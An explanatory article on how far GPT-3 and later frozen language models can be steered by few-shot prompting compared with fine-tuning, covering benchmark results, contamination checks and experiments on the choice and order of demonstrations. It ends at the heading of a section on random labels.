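# Few-shot prompting of GPT-3 and how far a frozen language model can be steered without changing its weights

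## What it means to steer a language model without changing its weights

Few-shot prompting means putting a few worked examples of a task in a language model's input to get the model to do that task. It became a standard technique after *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described GPT-3, a language model built by OpenAI. With a few dozen examples in its input and no further training, GPT-3 could translate sentences, answer trivia questions and add three-digit numbers. Before then, people usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of examples, which changed its weights. Researchers still disagree about how closely a well-chosen input alone can match the results of such training.

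"Steering" here means getting a model to do a chosen task or behave in a chosen way, by any method. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean adding vectors to a network's intermediate results while it runs.

### From text to probabilities

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that it comes next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The network produces a score for each candidate: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax then turns the scores $u_i$ into probabilities:

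$$p(w_i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The four words have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the network again on the longer sequence.

The scores are the end product of a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the fixed numbers that go into it. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Training sets their values. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, charges it a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $D$ for the training text, the aim, as Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write it, is

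$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{\mathbf{x} \in D} \sum_i \log p_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_0, \ldots, x_i).$$

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in this way. A model with only this training is called a base model, and Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 as a base model. The assistants that companies sell today are trained further, first on instructions paired with good responses and then on people's preferences between responses. Any trained model is frozen while its weights stay fixed and only its input changes. But a frozen assistant's weights already reflect a good deal of training in following prompts, so its successes are not evidence about what a base model could do with the same input.

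The same weights can give different answers to different prompts because a model's output depends on both its weights and its input. Similarly, the value of 3*x* changes with *x* although the 3 is fixed, and GPT-3 has 175 billion such constants. Given the prompt "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:", a capable model assigns "positive" a higher probability than "negative". Replacing "like" with "hate" should reverse that order. Models learn to use the input this way because each word in the training text depended on the words before it, often from many sentences back, and the weights had to capture that dependence to lower the training loss.

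A prompt is the text placed before the model's answer. It may contain instructions, examples, background material or all three. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Jurafsky and Martin note that the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 runs to 1,700 words. The context window limits the length of the whole input. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once. The models on Anthropic's *Claude Platform* in late 2026 accept up to a million tokens, or roughly 555,000 words by Anthropic's estimate.

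### The two routes, with film reviews as the example

Let $x$ be a film review and $y$ the verdict on it. Prompting leaves $\theta$ alone and changes what the probability is conditional on:

$$p_\theta(y \mid \text{prompt}, x)$$

Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task or behaviour, replaces the weights with new ones:

$$p_{\theta + \Delta}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the list of changes, one for each weight. The simplest way to take the first route is a zero-shot prompt, which contains an instruction and no examples:

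```
Decide whether the film review is positive or negative.

Review: The plot creaks, but I laughed from start to finish.
Sentiment:
```

The network runs over these few dozen tokens, and a program compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The task requires no computation in advance and adds only one sentence of text to storage.

A few-shot prompt adds demonstrations, each a sample input with its correct output:

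```
Decide whether the film review is positive or negative.

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Sentiment: negative

Review: The best performance of her career.
Sentiment: positive

Review: The plot creaks, but I laughed from start to finish.
Sentiment:
```

The network performs the same computation on a longer input, which contains the demonstrations as well as the new review. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, drawn at random from a task's training examples, because that was how many fit in the context window. Larger windows have since allowed many-shot prompts, which contain hundreds or thousands of demonstrations.

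How the experimenter words the possible answers and reads one off the model can shift a score even when the weights and the task stay the same. Comparing the probabilities of two answers always picks one of them, even if the model gives a third word, such as "mixed", a much higher probability than either. Letting the model generate freely would reveal this. A longer answer tends to have a lower total probability because it multiplies more factors, so when the possible answers differed in length, Brown and colleagues usually compared the likelihood per token. They also gave two-way choices meaningful names, such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0.

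Fine-tuning starts from a data set:

```
Two hours I will never get back.      -> negative
The best performance of her career.   -> positive
(several thousand more pairs)
```

The training program runs the network on each review, computes the penalty on the correct verdict and adjusts the weights, repeating this over the data until the verdicts are good enough. After training, the input can be the review alone, because $\Delta$ now in effect contains the instruction. However, fine-tuning produces a second model as big as the first. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that one copy of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, so a hundred fine-tuned versions would need 35 terabytes.

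If the frozen model sorts reviews better with the demonstrations than without them, that improvement is in-context learning, which means any gain at a task that comes from the contents of a frozen model's prompt. GPT-3's training text surely included film reviews and verdicts on them, so two demonstrations might only identify a task the model could already do. This is called task recognition. If the demonstrations instead labelled every good review "negative" and every bad one "positive", the model would have to work out a new rule from the prompt to follow them, which is called task learning. Brown and colleagues meant "in-context learning" to cover both and did not claim to know which one they were seeing.

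### Soft prompts and LoRA

Prompt tuning and prefix tuning fall between writing a prompt and retraining a whole model. A language model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token in its input. A prompt made of ordinary tokens, known as a hard prompt, can therefore only supply vectors from a fixed table. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors whose values are learned in training, and the frozen model receives it in place of words. Prompt tuning, the method Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) present in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trains these vectors at the input layer. Prefix tuning is a variant that trains vectors at every layer. For the largest version of Google's T5 model, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers, compared with 11 billion in a fine-tuned copy of the model.

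LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the weights. It replaces some of the network's weight matrices, each written $W_0$, with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, and it trains only $B$ and $A$. A 12,288-by-12,288 matrix in GPT-3 holds about 151 million weights. If $B$ and $A$ are four numbers wide, they hold about 98,000 between them. Hu and colleagues reduced the file for one task to about 35 megabytes.

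Soft prompts and LoRA both need labelled examples and access to the inside of the model, as full fine-tuning does. Both also leave the original weights unchanged on disk, which is why papers on either method describe the model as "frozen". During use, a model with a soft prompt processes the input with its original weights $\theta$, as it would with a written prompt, whereas a model with LoRA uses $\theta + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ takes little storage. A soft prompt therefore belongs with prompting and LoRA with fine-tuning, although soft prompts, unlike written ones, cannot be composed by hand or, in most cases, read. Lester and colleagues could interpret little in theirs beyond the label words they had used to initialize them.

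### Practice before GPT-3

In the two years before GPT-3, researchers usually followed the procedure in Google's *BERT* paper (2018). They trained a network once on unlabelled text, then fine-tuned all the weights of a separate copy on labelled data for each task. This worked very well on benchmarks, but Brown and colleagues had three objections. Every new task required a new data set of thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. A large model fine-tuned on a narrow data set may come to depend on accidental patterns in it, so that its score exaggerates its ability. Finally, people can do most language tasks after a short instruction or a couple of examples.

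OpenAI had already tried the alternative on a smaller model. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They reasoned that a general system should model $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$, and that ordinary language can state the task. Web pages contain many accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as a French proverb followed by its English translation. A network that predicts such passages well has to some extent learned to translate.

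The results were mostly poor. On questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answers. That equalled or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 examples, but the best fine-tuned system was close to the human score of 89. On factual questions with no passage to consult, GPT-2 got 4.1% right, compared with 30 to 50% for systems that could look things up. Its translations from French scored 11.5 on the standard 100-point scale, against 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations. Radford and colleagues judged prompting alone "far from use-able" in practice. OpenAI said in its announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that it expected fine-tuning to help but had not yet tested this thoroughly.

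One of these experiments held the weights fixed and varied only the prompt. To get summaries of news articles, Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after each article. GPT-2 averaged 21.4 with this prompt and 15.0 without it on a measure of overlap with human-written summaries. The prompt clearly steered the model, but the summaries were still poor, scoring barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article (21.0).

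Radford and colleagues called their tests of GPT-2 "zero-shot" because no weights changed, but for translation and factual questions they put example pairs in the input. Their paper is easy to misread today because Brown and colleagues later established the usage under which such prompts are few-shot. The prompts worked poorly, but GPT-2's factual score was still several times that of the smallest model in the same series, and Brown and colleagues bet that GPT-2 was too small. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2, and its few-shot scores came near those of fine-tuned systems on many tests and passed them on a few.

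### Reach, reliability and cost

"How far can a frozen model be steered?" runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

A task is within a frozen model's reach if there is any prompt with which the model does it. One successful prompt is enough to establish this, but a failed one shows very little because so many others remain untried. GPT-3 used the same tokenizer as GPT-2, with 50,257 possible tokens, so its 2,048-token window admits about $10^{9628}$ different texts. GPT-2's score of 4.1% on factual questions is therefore only a lower bound on what prompting could get from it. The answers may have been missing from the weights, or Radford and colleagues may have asked for them badly, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

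A prompt is reliable if it keeps working on new inputs and when it is reworded in ways a person would consider equivalent. A review sorter that does well with "Sentiment:" but badly with "Opinion:" can do the task, but not reliably. Ostermann and colleagues surveyed the literature, without running experiments of their own, and rate the reliability of prompting as mixed because results change with the phrasing and the order of examples. They rate fine-tuning as generally reliable on the task it targets, though it risks damaging the model's other abilities. Their ratings are coarse, and they warn that two methods with similar ratings can differ considerably in accuracy.

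Fine-tuning and prompting spread the cost of data, labour and computation differently. Fine-tuning is expensive once, when someone has to collect the examples and run the training. A prompt costs almost nothing to set up, but the model must process it at every use. If the review sorter's prompt has 2,000 tokens of demonstrations and the job is a million reviews, the demonstrations add up to two billion tokens. At Anthropic's list price for its Sonnet 5.5 model, 2 dollars per million input tokens, they cost 4,000 dollars. Anthropic also offers caching, which stores the work done on a repeated opening, and charges 10 cents per million tokens to reuse it. This lowers the cost to about 200 dollars, plus a charge for filling the cache. These prices make long prompts much less of a burden than they were for GPT-3's first users.

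For some developers, the availability of fine-tuning now matters more than its price. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told customers that it was changing access to its self-serve fine-tuning. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* states that the platform is winding down and no longer takes new users. Existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to the notice quoted in a customer's post on the company's forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

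## Benchmark tests of GPT-3 with examples in the prompt

Brown and colleagues tested how well GPT-3 performed with prompting alone, without fine-tuning, on more than two dozen existing data sets and several tasks of their own. The fine-tuned scores in their paper therefore come from other, smaller models. Only later work compared prompting with fine-tuning on GPT-3 itself.

### The experiment

OpenAI trained eight models of the same design, mostly on filtered web pages. The smallest had 125 million weights, and the largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion. All eight had a 2,048-token context window.

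Brown and colleagues tested every model with zero-shot, one-shot (a single demonstration) and few-shot prompts. They usually drew a new set of demonstrations for each test question. More demonstrations usually helped, but not always, so when a benchmark had a separate development set (labelled questions for tuning a system before the real test), they tried several numbers of demonstrations on it and used the best number on the test set.

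They also used the development sets to choose how to score answers. On three multiple-choice benchmarks they divided the probability of each answer by its probability without the question:

$$\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{“Answer:”})}$$

This stops a common phrase from being chosen just because it is common. They used it for those three benchmarks because it raised scores on the development sets, so the few-shot results include a little tuning on labelled data, although no weights changed.

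### Scores beside fine-tuned systems

The table compares some of GPT-3's scores with the best fine-tuned results that Brown and colleagues listed in 2020. CoQA and DROP scores measure word overlap with the right answer, the SuperGLUE score is an average of several measures, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
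|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions, with no documents to consult | 64.3 | 71.2 | 60.5 (68.0 with document search) |
| CoQA | Conversational questions about a passage | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SuperGLUE | Eight language tests, averaged | 58.2 (development set) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| WiC, one of the eight | Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 0 (development set) | 49.4 | 76.1 |
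| DROP | Questions about a passage that need counting or arithmetic | 23.6 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| RACE-h | High-school reading exams, multiple choice | 45.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

GPT-3's best result here was on trivia. Even without demonstrations, it beat an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 fine-tuned on the same kind of question. With 64 demonstrations, it also beat a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents. The demonstrations were other trivia questions, so the facts GPT-3 needed must already have been in its weights.

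GPT-3's score on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, rose from 14.4% zero-shot to 41.5% with examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike the training text. If so, the zero-shot score badly understated what GPT-3 could answer, and the examples mostly showed it what form an answer should take.

LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, shows the same effect more clearly. Nothing in the passage indicates that the next word must be the last, so a language model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank questions and put 15 solved ones in the prompt. GPT-3 then got 86.4% right, compared with 76.2% zero-shot and 68.0% for the best earlier system. With only one solved example, it scored 72.5%, lower than with none,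 perhaps because one example does not establish the pattern.

When GPT-3 translated Romanian into English, one example produced most of the improvement. It scored 19.9 zero-shot on the standard 100-point scale, 38.6 with one translated sentence in the prompt and 39.5 with 64. The best system trained on translated sentences scored 39.9. One sentence is too little to learn Romanian from, so GPT-3 must already have been able to translate it. Examples helped much less when GPT-3 translated English into Romanian. It reached only 21.0, while the best trained system scored 38.5. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was GPT-3's tokenizer, which OpenAI had developed for GPT-2 on almost entirely English text.

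Demonstrations could also change the kind of text that GPT-3 wrote. Given the opening of a news story, it often treated it as a tweet and added replies. With three complete news articles in the prompt, it reliably wrote a short article to fit a new headline. About 80 Americans then tried to tell its articles from real ones and were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 86% of the time about articles from a deliberately bad model.

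GPT-3 did worst on tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance, and several rewordings of the prompt did not help. It was also near chance on most of ANLI, a set of hard questions about whether one statement follows from another. Brown and colleagues suggest this may be because GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so nothing it computes for the first sentence can depend on the second. BERT and many other fine-tuned systems of the time did not have this restriction. Brown and colleagues did not test this explanation, since all eight of their models worked from left to right. It is also possible that a prompt they did not try would have worked.

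### Thirty-two demonstrations against 125,000 training examples

On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 received 32 demonstrations per task, or 256 across the eight tasks. It averaged 71.8, while Google's BERT-Large, fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0. On the development set, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 needed fewer than eight demonstrations per task to pass BERT-Large's overall score.

GPT-3 used far fewer task examples than BERT-Large, but it had almost 500 times as many weights and took nearly 600 times as much computation to train. The result shows that a huge model with a prompt can match a small fine-tuned model, but it doesn't show how fine-tuning would have affected GPT-3. The best fine-tuned system, which was also far smaller than GPT-3, scored 17 points higher than it.

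Each prompt contained 32 labelled examples. For six of the eight tasks, the program drew a new set of 32 for every test question, so a full run used many more. Someone with only 32 labelled examples would have had to use the same ones throughout, and an unlucky set could have hurt every answer.

GPT-3's scores also varied widely between the eight tasks. It beat BERT-Large on four of them. On COPA, which involves choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event, it scored 92.0 against 94.8 for the best fine-tuned system, but on WiC it was 27 points behind. A developer could therefore have learned little from the average of 71.8 about whether prompting would work for a new task.

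### Tasks made to test adaptation

A model can do well on an ordinary benchmark because its training text contained many similar questions. Brown and colleagues therefore created tasks that were less likely to appear in that text, including arithmetic problems and restoring words whose letters a program had scrambled.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
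| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.2% |
| Removing symbols inserted between letters | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word with its letters cycled round | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Restoring a reversed word | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The arithmetic tests used 2,000 random problems of each type, and few-shot prompts contained 50 solved examples. Accuracy fell quickly as the numbers grew, to about 25% on four-digit addition and 10% on five-digit addition. GPT-3 does not seem to have memorized the answers. A search of the training text for the three-digit problems, written in two common ways, found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers also contained mistakes such as failing to carry a one.

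But these results are weak evidence that GPT-3 learned arithmetic from the prompt. Adding one solved problem to the prompt raised its accuracy on two-digit addition from 76.9% to 99.6%, and a single example is too little to teach addition. More likely, GPT-3 could already add small numbers, and the example made clear what sort of answer should follow.

The word tasks are better evidence of learning. GPT-3 could hardly do them zero-shot, but with 100 demonstrations it could remove inserted symbols from two-thirds of the words, turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". Brown and colleagues concluded that it appeared to learn these tasks from the prompt, though they could not rule out similar examples in the training text.

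The zero-shot prompts may exaggerate the contrast. The sample prompts in the paper's appendix use the same instruction for every word task: "Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word". This is misleading for symbol removal, because the letters are already in order. Some of the rise from 8% to 67% may therefore come from the examples clarifying the task. The paper does not report a test with an instruction to delete the symbols, which would have helped to separate this effect from any improvement at the task itself.

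GPT-3 failed to reverse words at every model size and with any number of demonstrations. One likely reason is that its tokenizer split text into chunks averaging about 0.7 of a word, so the model had no direct access to individual letters. Newer experiments partly support this explanation. In *Byte Language Models* (2026), models that processed text one byte at a time (one character, in English) scored at least 99% at inserting and deleting characters, while models of the same sizes that used word pieces scored between 17% and 41%.

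A model with access to a word's letters may still be unable to reverse them. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) added spelling information to the token vectors of a model with 816 million weights. The model got better at counting letters but reversed none of 100 words, usually spelling them forwards instead. It is tiny by current standards, so its failure is weak evidence of what larger models can do.

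Formatting affects these tasks too. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) reuses the symbol-removal task but puts spaces between the characters, so that the tokenizer matters less. The accuracy of its 1.2-billion-weight models varied widely with the formatting, so the paper relies more on the probability the models assigned to the right answer.

Brown and colleagues also gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words and had it use them in sentences. Given a definition of "screeg" as swinging a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote that "we screeghed at each other for several minutes". The grammar is plausible, but the usage is slightly off. They tried only five words and did not score the results, so this is more an illustration than a test.

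### Model size and the gain from demonstrations

The paper's central claim is that larger models make better use of demonstrations. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did. Brown and colleagues warned against treating this average as a rigorous measure, and the individual results support that warning.

On the SuperGLUE development set, demonstrations raised the smallest model's average from 40.6 to 50.2 and GPT-3's from 58.2 to 73.2, gains of about 10 and 15 points. However, these averages include WiC, on which all eight models scored 0 without demonstrations. A model that gave the same answer every time would have got about half of the WiC questions right, so the zeros probably mean that the answers came out in the wrong form. Without WiC, the gains fall to about 4 and 9 points. GPT-3 still gains more than the smallest model, but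 much of the apparent benefit of demonstrations came from WiC.

Other benchmarks fit the claim less well. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a short description, demonstrations changed the score by less than a point at every model size. On TriviaQA, they added 3 points for the smallest model and 16 for the one with 13 billion weights, but only 7 for GPT-3. GPT-3 had less room to improve because its zero-shot score was much higher, but demonstrations also removed a smaller share of its errors (19%, compared with 27% for the 13-billion-weight model).

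The claim does fit LAMBADA and symbol removal. The fill-in-the-blank prompts that raised GPT-3's LAMBADA score by 10 points lowered the smallest model's by 21. With 100 demonstrations of symbol removal, the smallest model succeeded 0.1% of the time, the 13-billion-weight model 27% and GPT-3 67%. In both cases a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from the prompt, so size plausibly matters more there than on HellaSwag, which is close to ordinary text prediction.

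Even where the trend is clear, it can't be attributed to size alone. All eight models trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones also used far more computation and became better at predicting text in general. Many of GPT-3's scores have turned out not to require its size. *Think Twice* (2026) lists Qwen3 8B, a base model with about a twentieth as many weights as GPT-3, at 59.0 on DROP, where GPT-3 scored 36.5. On TriviaQA, which depends more on stored facts, Qwen3 8B scored 64.9, still below GPT-3's 71.2. The two studies used different prompts and scoring programs, so only the large difference on DROP means much.

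### Test questions in the training data

A model trained on much of the web may also have trained on the test questions. OpenAI tried to remove any overlap before training, but a bug left some in, mainly in long documents such as books. Retraining was too expensive, so Brown and colleagues looked for test items that shared a run of words, usually 8 to 13, with the training text. They then compared GPT-3's score on the remaining "clean" items with its score on the full test.

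The researchers flagged more than half the items on a quarter of the benchmarks as possibly overlapping with the training data, but most scores barely changed when those items were removed. GPT-3 got 71.2% on all of TriviaQA and 71.3% on the unflagged items. Many of the flags were false alarms. On DROP, 93% of the items had some overlap, but every match the researchers inspected contained only the passage, not the questions or answers.

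Brown and colleagues found more reason for concern on two benchmarks. The training text contained 132 of the 273 items in the Winograd test of pronoun meaning, in a different format. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the score was about 3 points lower on items not found in the training text. A much smaller model, with less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop, so those items may have been harder. They could not prove this and marked both results with an asterisk. They dropped several other benchmarks because almost all of their text was in the training data.

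Rescoring GPT-3 on only the clean test items, those that share no long run of words with its training data, has a basic weakness as a check for memorization. As "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" acknowledges, the clean items may be easier or harder than the rest, which could hide an effect of memorization or imitate one. Matching runs of words also misses paraphrased questions. Still, scores changed little across many benchmarks, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain GPT-3's overall results.

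For some newer base models, the problem is much worse. For *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four public base models ordinary few-shot prompts on 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after they had answered. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers. It reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA this way, a science quiz on which GPT-3 had scored 65.4%. ERNIE scored 98.6% on it, but only 14.2% when the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions. This correction is harsh because the model could perhaps have answered some of those questions anyway. The same correction lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's scores by only 1.5 points on average over the 20 benchmarks. A high few-shot score today may therefore mean much less for one model than for another.

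### Newer models on the same kinds of task

GPT-3's scores are now mainly of historical interest. In the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), a recent base model given five demonstrations scored 83.3% on TriviaQA and 90.1% on HellaSwag, compared with GPT-3's few-shot scores of 71.2% and 79.3%.

Small sums are no longer difficult, even for small base models. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA 3 got every problem right in a set of simple additions. The leading models of 2025 still made mistakes on longer sums when they could not run code. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues had several of them add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models already made some errors at 20 digits. Many of the errors were failures to carry correctly, as with GPT-3, and in others the models misaligned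 the digits of the two numbers. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts, but none helped much.

Letting a model write out intermediate steps helps. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 answered 98.4% of addition problems correctly at its highest reasoning setting and 76.6% at its lowest. The weights are the same at both settings, but GPT-5's developers had trained it to reason this way, so the result does not show how accurate a base model could be with prompting alone.

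Language models have been slower to improve at tasks involving individual characters. GPT-4o, the best model tested in *CharBench* (2025), scored 70.7% on questions about counting and locating letters in words. In July 2026, *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* reported that leading models still made mistakes when copying long strings of characters, and made more as the strings grew longer.

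### What the GPT-3 researchers left open

Brown and colleagues thought that scaling up pure prediction would probably reach a limit, even with better prompts, and that other methods would probably have to supplement it. Training to predict text gives every token equal weight, whether or not it matters, and they thought that useful assistants might need to pursue goals instead of only making predictions. The directions they named included learning goals from people, reinforcement learning (which trains a model by rewarding good outputs), and training on images as well as text.

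The wording of a prompt can also steer GPT-3 in ways its writer neither wants nor notices. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reported that, given a prompt such as "The detective was a", GPT-3 was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one for 83% of 388 occupations. Adding "competent" before the occupation made the average bias towards male words considerably stronger, while adding "incompetent" left it almost unchanged.

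The main uncertainty is whether GPT-3 was learning tasks from its prompt or only recognizing them. Brown and colleagues described a range of possibilities. At one end, the training text contains examples just like those in the prompt. Further along, the model recognizes a familiar task in a new format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as answering questions. At the far end, it learns a skill from scratch. They thought GPT-3's place on this range probably varied by task, with translation clearly learned in training and word scrambling more likely to be learned from scratch.

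How far prompting can go depends on whether a frozen model can learn from the demonstrations in its prompt or only uses them to identify the task. If it only identifies the task, no number of examples will get it to do something its training did not prepare it for. If it can learn from them, a longer context window might replace some fine-tuning. The benchmark scores are not enough to tell which is true, because correct demonstrations should help in either case. Researchers later tested the question by altering the demonstrations, for example by including wrong answers.

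## Experiments that alter the examples in the prompt

To find out which parts of a prompt matter, researchers keep the weights, the task and the test questions the same, change one feature of the demonstrations, and measure accuracy again. Any difference beyond chance comes from that feature. Changing which demonstrations appear, or their order, tests how reliable prompting is. Changing their labels (the answers attached to them) helps show whether a model learns a task from the prompt or only recognizes one it already learned in training.

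Many of these experiments use SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Half are positive and half negative, so guessing scores about 50%.

### The choice and order of demonstrations

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, drew ten sets of four reviews labelled positive or negative and gave each set, in all 24 possible orders, to a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights. Changing only the order could move the model's accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. In another test, with two labelled reviews, the model scored 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one came first.

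Adding demonstrations did not reliably improve accuracy, which still varied widely with 16 demonstrations. On film reviews, the full-size GPT-3 was much more consistent than the smaller version. Over five random sets of four demonstrations, it averaged 93.6% with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 59.1% and 10.2 points for the smaller version. But on CB, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the full-size model's standard deviation was 19.4 points.

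Zhao and colleagues traced much of this instability to three biases. GPT-3 tended to repeat whichever answer was most common in the prompt, and it also favoured answers near the prompt's end. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the 2.7-billion-weight model classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative. The third bias was towards words common in ordinary text. On a test with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

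The usual result is that one answer gets too much probability on every question, which is possible to correct without more labelled data. Zhao and colleagues replaced the new review with something that has no content, such as "N/A", and recorded the probability of each answer $y$. They then divided the probabilities for a real review $x$ by these:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid \text{demonstrations}, x)}{p_\theta(y \mid \text{demonstrations}, \text{“N/A”})}$$

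Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.70 to "positive" and 0.30 to "negative" when the input is "N/A", and 0.60 and 0.40 when the input is a lukewarm review. Without correction, it labels the review "positive". The corrected scores are 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 for "positive" and 0.40/0.30 = 1.33 for "negative", so the label changes to "negative". With two possible answers, the correction is equivalent to raising the cut-off for "positive" from 0.50 to 0.70. Brown and colleagues had used a similar division on three benchmarks, but their divisor left out the demonstrations and so could not correct for biases that the demonstrations caused.

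The table gives average accuracy with four demonstrations before and after this correction, which Zhao and colleagues call contextual calibration. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Task | 2.7 billion weights, before | After | 175 billion weights, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 59.1 (10.2) | 79.9 (7.8) | 93.6 (3.3) | 94.3 (1.0) |
| News topics (AG News) | 43.3 (8.3) | 71.1 (8.5) | 61.0 (10.9) | 85.9 (1.3) |
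| Whether a statement follows (CB) | 43.5 (11.9) | 54.2 (4.7) | 45.2 (19.4) | 60.7 (6.7) |
| Factual recall (LAMA) | 35.8 (3.8) | 37.4 (3.4) | 62.0 (2.4) | 61.8 (2.9) |

Calibration helped a great deal on news topics and hardly at all on factual recall. It only changes how a program converts the model's probabilities into an answer, so it requires access to those probabilities. This simple change can add 25 points, so a low few-shot score may badly understate what a model can do. For example, with one uncorrected prompt, the model classified too many reviews as positive, but a probability cut-off of 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate.

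An order of examples that works well with one model can work badly with another, so a developer cannot count on reusing it. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave the same four film reviews in all 24 orders to several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. One order produced 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. When they ranked the orders by accuracy for each model, the rankings for the 2.7-billion-weight and full-size versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of 0.05, almost zero. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the full-size model did about equally well with every order on this task, so its ranking may be mostly noise.

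Calibration raised accuracy in these tests too, but large differences between orders remained. Lu and colleagues note that, by comparison, fine-tuning a model on a full data set from different random starting points usually gives scores with a standard deviation below one point. Later models have the same problem with order. *Order Matters* (2025) compares the effects of choosing and ordering demonstrations, and also reports that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

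### Prompts chosen with extra labelled data

A developer can cope with this instability by trying many prompts on labelled questions and keeping the best. But those questions are then a kind of training data, even if they never appear in the prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how much the performance of prompting depended on them. They used 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born, with about 12 wordings of each, and tested nine models, ranging from one with 82 million weights to GPT-3.

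The study used only five labelled examples for each kind of question. One of its two methods for choosing a prompt's wording took each example in turn as a test question, used the other four as demonstrations, and picked the wording that gave the right answers the highest probability. On average, the chosen wordings were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones available. With full-size GPT-3, the method found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. With most of the smaller models, its choice beat the average wording only about 56% of the time.

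This finding concerns how much labelled data prompting needs and how reliable it is, not how far a prompt can steer the model. Someone with a thousand labelled examples for choosing a prompt could also fine-tune a model on them, so Perez and colleagues argue that a fair comparison would give both methods the same total amount of labelled data. Brown and colleagues did not count the development questions when they compared GPT-3 with BERT-Large.

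### Random labels

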